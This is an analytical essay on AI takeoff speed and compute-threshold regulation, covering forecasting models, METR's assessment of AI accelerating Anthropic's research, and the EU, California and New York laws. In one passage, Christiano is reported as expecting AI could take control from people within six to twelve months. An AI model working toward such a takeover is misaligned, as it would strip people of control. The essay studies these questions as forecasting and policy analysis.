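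This is because an agent with good tests can find and repair its own mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong on 5% of steps and any uncorrected error ruins the project. It then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. If it catches 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.5%, and it can manage about 138 steps with the same chance of success. As it approaches catching every error, the possible length grows without limit, even though its accuracy on each step rises by less than one more percentage point. This gives some support to the faster-than-exponential curve that Lifland and Jurkovic's critic attacked, but only where checking takes little effort. In Redwood Research's analysis, judgement and taste were improving much more slowly, and requiring 90% reliability would cut the feasible task length to something more like hours or days.

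Mathematical proofs are easy to check, but they are scored all or nothing, because a proof with one irreparable gap proves nothing. Steady improvement could therefore have produced the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI's agents found in 88 hours, even though it looked sudden. Suppose a company makes 10,000 independent attempts at a problem. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the company has about a 10% chance of a proof. If a better model raises each attempt's chance to one in 10,000, the company's chance rises to 63%. The real agents were probably not independent, and one new idea could have mattered more than the number of attempts. To tell whether the solution came from steady improvement or a new idea, we would need to know how far earlier models got on the same problem with the same resources.

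## How does the choice of model change the argument over takeoff speed?

People who disagree about takeoff speed usually also disagree about how innovation works. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated for several weeks on their shared blog whether one AI project could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. They had little data from machine learning, so they argued from brains, economies and nuclear reactors.

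### Master keys or accumulated know-how

Yudkowsky thought a few insights could each make many problems solvable at once. He compared such an insight to a master key and gave the example of calculus, which made many hard questions about motion routine. His main evidence was that the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have far more than three times as much technology. If evolution needed only a few changes to produce this difference, AI researchers might need only a few as well. On a tech tree, general intelligence would be a single node with arrows leading to a huge number of others.

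An AI could then use each improvement to find the next. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction could sustain itself only if each generation of neutrons was at least as large as the last. It doubled about every two minutes when each generation was 1.0006 times as large, and would have died out at 0.9994 times. The physicists crossed the threshold by adding one more layer like the others.

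Hanson replied that innovation is rarely so lumpy. Most of its value comes from a huge number of small improvements, and he thought intelligence was similar, because a capable mind needs a lot of particular knowledge that no single insight can supply. Companies also trade with one another, hire each other's staff and copy what works, so gains spread across many firms. Hanson still thought the world economy might one day double within weeks or months, judging by how much farming and then industry had sped up growth, but he doubted that one project would capture that growth.

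AI's record since then partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The transformer looks like one of Yudkowsky's master keys, especially if its advantage grows with compute, while the speedrun records look like Hanson's small improvements. But Google published the transformer and competitors used it, so even a large advance didn't leave one company far ahead.

That spread may matter less if progress speeds up. If the leader starts moving ten times as fast, a rival's three-month lag grows from three months of progress at the old pace to two and a half years. Hanson's case therefore depends on followers speeding up too, which would be harder if the leader kept its best research models to itself.

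### A slightly worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many people will be trying, and the worse version is usually easier to make and would already be worth a lot of money. The world would therefore change a great deal before the most powerful system arrived.

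Christiano made the idea of a slow takeoff precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

The argument is weakest for technologies that have no useful, slightly worse version, such as a reactor just short of sustaining itself. It also assumes that people are looking for new inventions. An easy invention can go unmade for centuries, as the hourglass did, but AI companies now compete for quite small advantages, so this assumption looks much safer for AI.

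World output is a less reliable measure of takeoff speed, because a laboratory could use a slightly worse AI to build a much better one before most of the economy had adopted either. Progress would then be continuous inside the laboratory, as Christiano expected, but still look sudden to people outside it.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months. This view is consistent with Christiano's argument about continuity, because a curve with no jumps can still be extremely steep.

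### The research equation

Economists have an equation for this kind of growth:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

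While people do the research, effort (R) grows only as fast as companies can hire. Steady progress then requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β, where A is efficiency, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, 10% more effort each year supports roughly 20% more efficiency each year.

Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If β is larger, progress slows down even when every researcher is automated.

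Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months:

| β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 41% longer | 37 years |

Like the ever-shorter doublings in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the top row reaches infinity in a finite time, here under 21 months, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow growth before then. But the table does show how Yudkowsky's reactor analogy and Christiano's continuity can both hold. A never jumps in any row, and the outcome depends on which side of a line λ and β fall on, just as it depended on the neutron ratio in Chicago.

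Nobody knows these exponents well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress could change nearly tenfold if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. It also suggests that most of this progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If so, the historical record reflects growing computing budgets as well as researchers' ideas, and it would overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

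### Are the milestones causes?

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the equation into a fuller model of takeoff. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. In his model, automating tasks adds to research effort, which improves the software. Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks.

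The speed of takeoff depends largely on the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes four years. If AI's help makes each factor of ten take 30% less time than the one before, crossing it takes about two and a half years. If the gap is only tenfold, crossing it takes one year even without that help.

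Much of the old debate is therefore about how wide the gap is. Yudkowsky's master key would make it narrow, because most research tasks would come within reach at nearly the same time, while Hanson's many small pieces of know-how would make it wide. Davidson had to guess the width, since nobody has yet automated all the tasks. His model gave AGI in 2040 with its original settings, and newer data on compute and algorithms moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

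The AI Futures Model, which replaced benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from METR's measurements of task length instead of comparisons with the brain. It gives its results as dates for named milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* could replace an AI project's entire coding staff.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* also matches the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them, which makes human AI researchers obsolete.
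- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

The milestones are labels on a continuous process, although they look like a tech tree. The same formulas run from beginning to end, so removing the milestones' names from the code would leave every simulated history unchanged. The labels are useful because different things limit progress near each milestone. For example, once AI does nearly all the coding, faster coding hardly helps because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

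From then on, the model depends mostly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and interpreting results. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the last. In the fastest cases, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is the same comparison between λ and β as before.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after allowing for factors outside the model, such as AI improving chip production. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo called the model the best existing one of AI research automation, but trusted its takeoff predictions less than its predicted dates. AI Futures Project says that many of the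 model's settings are intuitive guesses.

### What weak links do to growth

Economists tend to expect far smaller effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, discusses a paper by growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by about 4% by 2040, and any explosion in growth might become detectable sometime after 2100. Growth is slow in the paper because of weak links, which are tasks that limit total output however much the others improve.

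Their effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for too little of another. At an elasticity of one half, output follows a simple formula:

Y = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + …)

Each w is a task's weight, the weights add up to 1, and each x is how much of that task gets done compared with today. If AI perfects tasks with half the total weight, their terms shrink to zero and Y can't exceed 1/0.5, or twice today's output. A merely tenfold improvement gets most of the way there:

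| Weight of the improved tasks | Output if AI does them 10 times as well | Output if AI does them perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

The limit rises if people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. In the first row, getting twice as much of the remaining work done would raise the limit from two to four. Moving people helps much more when the remaining work is talking to customers than when it is waiting for a computer to finish.

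Weak links also imply that if AI gradually takes over every task, growth will be held down for a long time and then speed up sharply near the end. Forecasters of slow growth rarely emphasise this. The table's last column rises from 10 to 100 between 90% and 99% of tasks automated, and then without limit. An economist watching the first 90% could reasonably expect modest effects shortly before very large ones. Jones and Tonetti's conclusion holds only if some important tasks stay hard to automate for decades.

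Coey doubts that their model, fitted to more than 40 years of data, can settle the argument over takeoff speed. The model spreads new ideas equally across all tasks, although a company would have strong reason to aim its research at the worst bottleneck. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't specifically improve AI. It has no stock of digital workers that could grow faster than the human population. Within each task, machines replace people instead of making them more productive. Coey also suspects that AI will change the parameters of research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better directions.

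These are good reasons to doubt the 2100 date, but Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Directing research at a bottleneck also doesn't guarantee removing it. For example, clinical trials are still slow, though drug companies have long wanted faster ones.

### Is experiment compute the weak link?

An AI company could get around many of the economy's weak links by using AI for its own research. But researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a million automated researchers couldn't be very productive with only enough chips for one experiment.

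There is little direct evidence on how far researchers can substitute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from the spending and staffing of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the model, the estimate implies that researchers and compute can easily replace each other. In another, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the leading models, it implies that they cannot. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Sometimes they can, as when Muon spread from the speedrun to much larger models. But a method that helps mainly at scale may look unremarkable until someone pays for a large experiment.

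Better research taste could ease the compute limit. If one experiment in 20 produces a useful result, and AI raises that to one in five, researchers can get four times as many useful results from the same chips. The AI Futures Model relies heavily on this effect. But researchers learn taste partly from experimental results, so taste may also depend on compute.

The choice of elasticity matters just as much when interpreting today's numbers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing put the daily amount per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. In July, METR (2026) pointed out that the value of the extra code depends on how well it can replace other research work. If coding is half of research by weight, the possibilities are:

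| Elasticity | Research output with 8 times the code | With 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| One | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.5 times | 23 times |

In the top row, the extra code after the first eightfold increase is almost worthless. METR also mentions that researchers may write code that adds nothing to the research, because coding with AI is fun.

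### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from a single company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that researchers from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They reviewed computing budgets, staffing, surveys and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

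METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies brought it down to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding is hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

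It is also unclear whether the acceleration is a one-off jump or a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change in pace. Suppose an index of ability used to rise by ten points a year and then rises by 20. Either a one-off gain of ten points on top of the old pace or a lasting doubling of the pace would explain that year. The next year, the index would rise by ten points if the gain was a one-off and by 20 or more if the change was lasting. Mowshowitz argues that data on internal models rules out the one-off explanation. The data does make it less likely, but a year is a short time in which to distinguish the two.

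Averages can mislead in a similar way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, total revenue grew faster, even if neither company's growth sped up.

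If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Overall progress combines better software with more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

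Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that it scales with the square root of each, so tripling software progress with the same experiments requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that it requires four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times after several months of faster progress, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from its internal models.

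The match is less impressive than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research showing that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. An experiment would be better, but METR (2026) found that its latest one had become unreliable, partly because more developers refused to work without AI. Their refusal is evidence that AI helps them, but it also means the study excludes the people AI probably helps most.

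Cotra's arithmetic also depends on the elasticity being one. If it were one half, with labour and experiments weighted equally, adding labour alone could at most double software progress, so the tripling would require more chips for experiments. If METR's estimates are right, either experiments limit progress less than that or Anthropic gave its researchers more compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the second explanation accounts for much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to run more experiments, and METR's confidence about training compute doesn't extend to the compute for those experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both triple, progress triples, and compute supplies 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli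 concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

His case rests on Anthropic's incentives, but the source of the acceleration matters for takeoff. A company can speed up research by shifting chips from customers to researchers, but only until it has no more chips to shift. The acceleration would then fade unless new chips arrived faster, whereas better AI researchers could sustain it by helping to build even better ones.

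*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from Anthropic's own models, that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. On the weak-link formula, even infinite productivity on a quarter of the work would speed up the whole by only a third. But AI also helps with the work that humans lead, so the 26% isn't an upper limit on its contribution.

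### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report changed many forecasts within days. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group had already been moving towards earlier dates. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

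They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and used several methods to forecast from there:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
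| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker support than it appears, because nearly all of them use the same few measurements from one company. If those measurements are too high, the dates based on them will all be too early.

Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Either that forecast was wrong or the new measurement is. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise the probability from 4% to only about 14%. If false alarms happened 2% of the time, the probability would rise to 56%. Keeping only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 treats the figure as nearly certain.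 Lifland and colleagues partly allowed for this. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implied slower growth in AI's contribution.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Earlier in the year, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that AI was very unlikely to be helping Anthropic's employees as much as working four times faster at everything would. He said he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe that it was.

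Ege Erdil of Mechanize is among the researchers who still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil also co-wrote the Mechanize essay, so someone can believe in a fixed order of technologies without expecting a fast takeoff.

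His forecast and the AI Futures Project's should diverge soon. If the project is right, by the end of 2027 human researchers will probably add nothing to a leading AI company's research. If experiments are a strict weak link, AI could be writing almost all the code by then, but the company would still be paying people to decide which experiments should get its chips.

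## How does the choice of model change the case for compute thresholds?

Lawmakers who want to monitor advanced AI have mostly started with training compute, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A compute threshold can be read as a *gate*, the point where dangerous abilities unlock, as on a tech tree, or as a *filter* that only selects which models deserve a closer look. A filter doesn't require anything special to happen at that amount of compute.

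### What the thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest general threshold. Under the July 2026 version of the law (the European Commission's *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such models fall into the *systemic risk* category, which carries extra duties.

California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The legislature added a second test, so the heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The final text of New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds (New York State Senate). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

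| Law | Threshold | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Also publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments |
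| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours; the larger companies must also file a disclosure statement |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report on security and share safety test results |

President Trump rescinded the US order in January 2025. The penalties in the state laws that followed are modest for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

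### Gate or filter?

The best-known defence of thresholds treats them as filters. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater abilities, and greater abilities with more risk. Each link is imperfect. If every link had a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute to determine who must notify regulators and run tests, and then use the test results to determine which safeguards a model needs.

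A correlation of 0.5 may be strong enough to use a compute threshold as a filter, which selects models for testing, but much too weak to use it as a gate, which blocks them. Suppose five of 200 new models are dangerous, and a threshold picks out 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Regulators using it as a filter would find four dangerous models by testing 20 instead of 200. Using it as a gate, they would block 16 harmless models and let one dangerous model through. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise concludes that compute thresholds shouldn't define when a risky activity may go ahead.

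The legal texts mostly support the filter reading. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls 10²⁵ FLOP an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust and supplement with tests of ability. A company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. California and New York define a frontier model by compute alone, but they mainly demand information.

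The EU has other rules of this kind. For example, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that number.

The AI Act resembles a gate in one respect, because companies above the threshold must reduce systemic risks as well as study them. Heim and Koessler reply that the detailed codes of practice can make the required measures depend on test results.

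Compute thresholds that would actually block training are still only proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends building limits into chips so that a training run above the cap would be impossible or prohibitively difficult. Someone can support a cap without believing that dangerous capabilities appear at a precise amount of compute. They might choose a low cap because nobody knows where the danger starts, though they would then have to accept blocking many harmless models.

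Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, mainly argues against using compute thresholds as a gate. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she asks whether a model's risks change at some inflection point in compute, and finds no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number. She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. That would be a serious problem for a gate, but it partly supports using thresholds as a filter, because we wouldn't need to test a model if we could predict its abilities from its compute.

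Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She points out that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But this comparison can't show that compute has stopped mattering, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of pieces of text, so the smaller model would use just as much compute as BLOOM if it trained on 22 times as much text.

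Her objections to the measurement itself apply to filters too. Under the 2023 US order, the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping biological data below half of the total. Missing a dangerous model is worse for a filter than a false alarm, which only creates some paperwork for a company, because the missed model may get no attention at all.

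### How quickly does a number go out of date?

Even a sensible compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁵/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The requirement falls a hundredfold, to 10²³ FLOP, after ln 100 / ln g years, which is about 4.2 years if g is 3.

The real rate is uncertain, and recent events have made it more so:

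| Basis for the rate | Yearly saving | Time from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's estimate for very small language models | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues' average for 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Algorithms make up 60% of AI progress | 8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Three times the pace that Ho and colleagues found | 23-fold | 1.5 years |

The third row comes from a guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If the rest is training compute growing fourfold a year, 60% implies a yearly saving of 4^(0.6/0.4), or eightfold, and 80% implies 256-fold. That range is too wide for a regulator to use in deciding when to revise the law. The last row follows from Cotra's arithmetic about Anthropic, and applies only if METR is right about the acceleration there and the company's methods spread to everyone else.

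All the rows also assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute, and if other methods behave the same way, small developers gain less. If a new method's advantage is 100-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP and grows with the cube root of compute, it would be only about 22-fold at 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP would then match one trained by the older method with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still well short of 10²⁵.

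If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, legislators who kept lowering the threshold to match would take it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in 4.2 years. Over the same period, the largest training runs, growing fourfold a year, would rise from 10²⁵ to over 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulators would then have to deal with every developer in between, including startups and university groups that never meant to compete with the leaders. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency is therefore a reason both to lower thresholds and to raise them.

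The laws lean towards following the frontier as it advances. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the category shifts as those models improve, even though the compute threshold stays the same. Beginning in January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they keep applying to frontier models. California's legislators also wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous later, and that the state might then need another law.

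It may be a mistake for the EU to have the Commission consider "increased hardware efficiency", as well as better algorithms, when updating the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. As Heim and Koessler explain, cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Cheaper chips are a reason to worry about how many companies the law covers, or who can build such a model, but not about whether the threshold still matches the same ability.

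### Who gains from cheaper training?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of better algorithms. The *access effect* lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given ability. The *performance effect* lets every developer, including the richest, build something better with the same budget. Because of this second effect, efficiency doesn't simply let everyone catch up, so the largest models are still worth watching.

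Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and one company can use that much compute while another can use only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the second company gets the ability after about 2.1 years without buying more chips. By then, the first company can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, so it is still ahead.

This is probably the best argument for a high threshold. If new dangers usually appear first in the models with the most compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues, regulators can find them and prepare before access widens. For instance, they might fix the software flaws that the new model can exploit. The threshold would do nothing about the second company, so a government would also need rules based on what a model can do.

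If algorithms improved three times as fast, the 2.1-year interval would shrink to about eight months. The example also assumes that both companies use the same methods. A leader with secret methods stays ahead longer, while a follower who learns from the leader's model may need much less time.

### Compute that the count misses

*Transformer* published its defence of compute thresholds when GPT-4 was still the model others were compared against and the best language models reliably had the most training compute. Since then, developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger initial training run.

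Reinforcement learning is the most important of these. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, because the later stages usually added only about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. That advice looks outdated now that reinforcement learning is central to reasoning models. The EU, California and New York count the later stages too. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning is a frontier model in California, but wouldn't be if only pretraining counted.

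Including reinforcement learning in the compute total doesn't fully solve the problem, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model much more than one used for pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of abilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it makes a threshold based on 2023 models harder to defend.

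*Distillation* means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student nearly as capable as its teacher but below 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU can still classify such a model by its abilities. An earlier version of New York's law, which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarises, also covered similarly capable models derived from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute. The final definition leaves out that provision.

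Developers and users can also spend more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or choosing the best of many answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after training, including some of these, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would perform like an unimproved one trained with 10²⁵. They argue that large models gain from the same techniques, so the ranking of models mostly stays the same.

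This defence of the filter is fair if everyone uses the tricks equally. But a company with a modest model and a lot of chips can choose to use far more compute when running it than its competitors do. Training compute is also the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or thousands of copies, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness, since no adjustment to a training threshold would capture it.

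### What does withholding compute achieve?

A compute threshold used as a filter only requires compute to be informative about a model's abilities. Withholding chips from a rival, or capping everyone's training runs, depends on compute being hard to replace. If a certain amount of compute were a strict prerequisite for some ability, withholding it would block that ability for as long as the restriction lasted, but if better algorithms can replace chips, the restriction only delays it.

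How long compute thresholds delay progress depends on what they restrict. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and compute budgets grow fourfold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips is then ln 10 / ln 12 years behind, or about 11 months, as long as its budget grows equally fast. Freezing a company's compute budget has a larger effect. An ability that needs 100 times today's effective compute would take about 1.9 years to reach with a growing budget and 4.2 years with a frozen one. That delay of 2.3 years would be longer for an ability that needs more effective compute.

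The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Four years later, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American ones. By the arithmetic above, we would expect even a company three months behind to have a little over half the leader's effective compute. Either the chip shortage has been milder than we would expect from the rules, or Chinese companies have made up for it with better algorithms and by learning from the leaders.

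We can't infer the delay directly from that gap, because without the controls Chinese companies might have been level with the Americans, ahead of them, or just as far behind for some other reason. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that export controls push Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, and that thresholds give everyone another reason to do so. The first effect is probably real, but the second is likely to be small except for models close to the threshold, because compute is so expensive that companies already have a strong reason to economise.

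Parallel invention makes it harder to delay a technology by restraining one developer. Suppose five companies are each trying to build a dangerous system, and their waiting times are independent and exponential, each with a mean of five years. The first success comes after one year on average. Stopping one company raises this to 1.25 years, a delay of three months. Stopping four raises it to five years.

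But those companies may not be independent. If the other four learn a lot from the leader, slowing the leader slows them too, and nobody knows how quickly they would advance alone.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the length of the delay.

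Such a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the pause, so the large training run can start with better methods, and competitors aren't waiting. But the number is a model's estimate for one company delaying one kind of work. A limit that applied to every leading company and also covered their experiments could cause a delay of far more than a few days.

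### Spending and moving thresholds

Some legislators have tried setting thresholds for spending as well as compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's original RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Legislators replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue rule to match California.

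A spending threshold corresponds to more compute as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years and drop out of the law's scope. This suits a law aimed at the richest developers, but it would be a bad way to track a particular ability, because better algorithms and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training a model with that ability until it falls out of scope.

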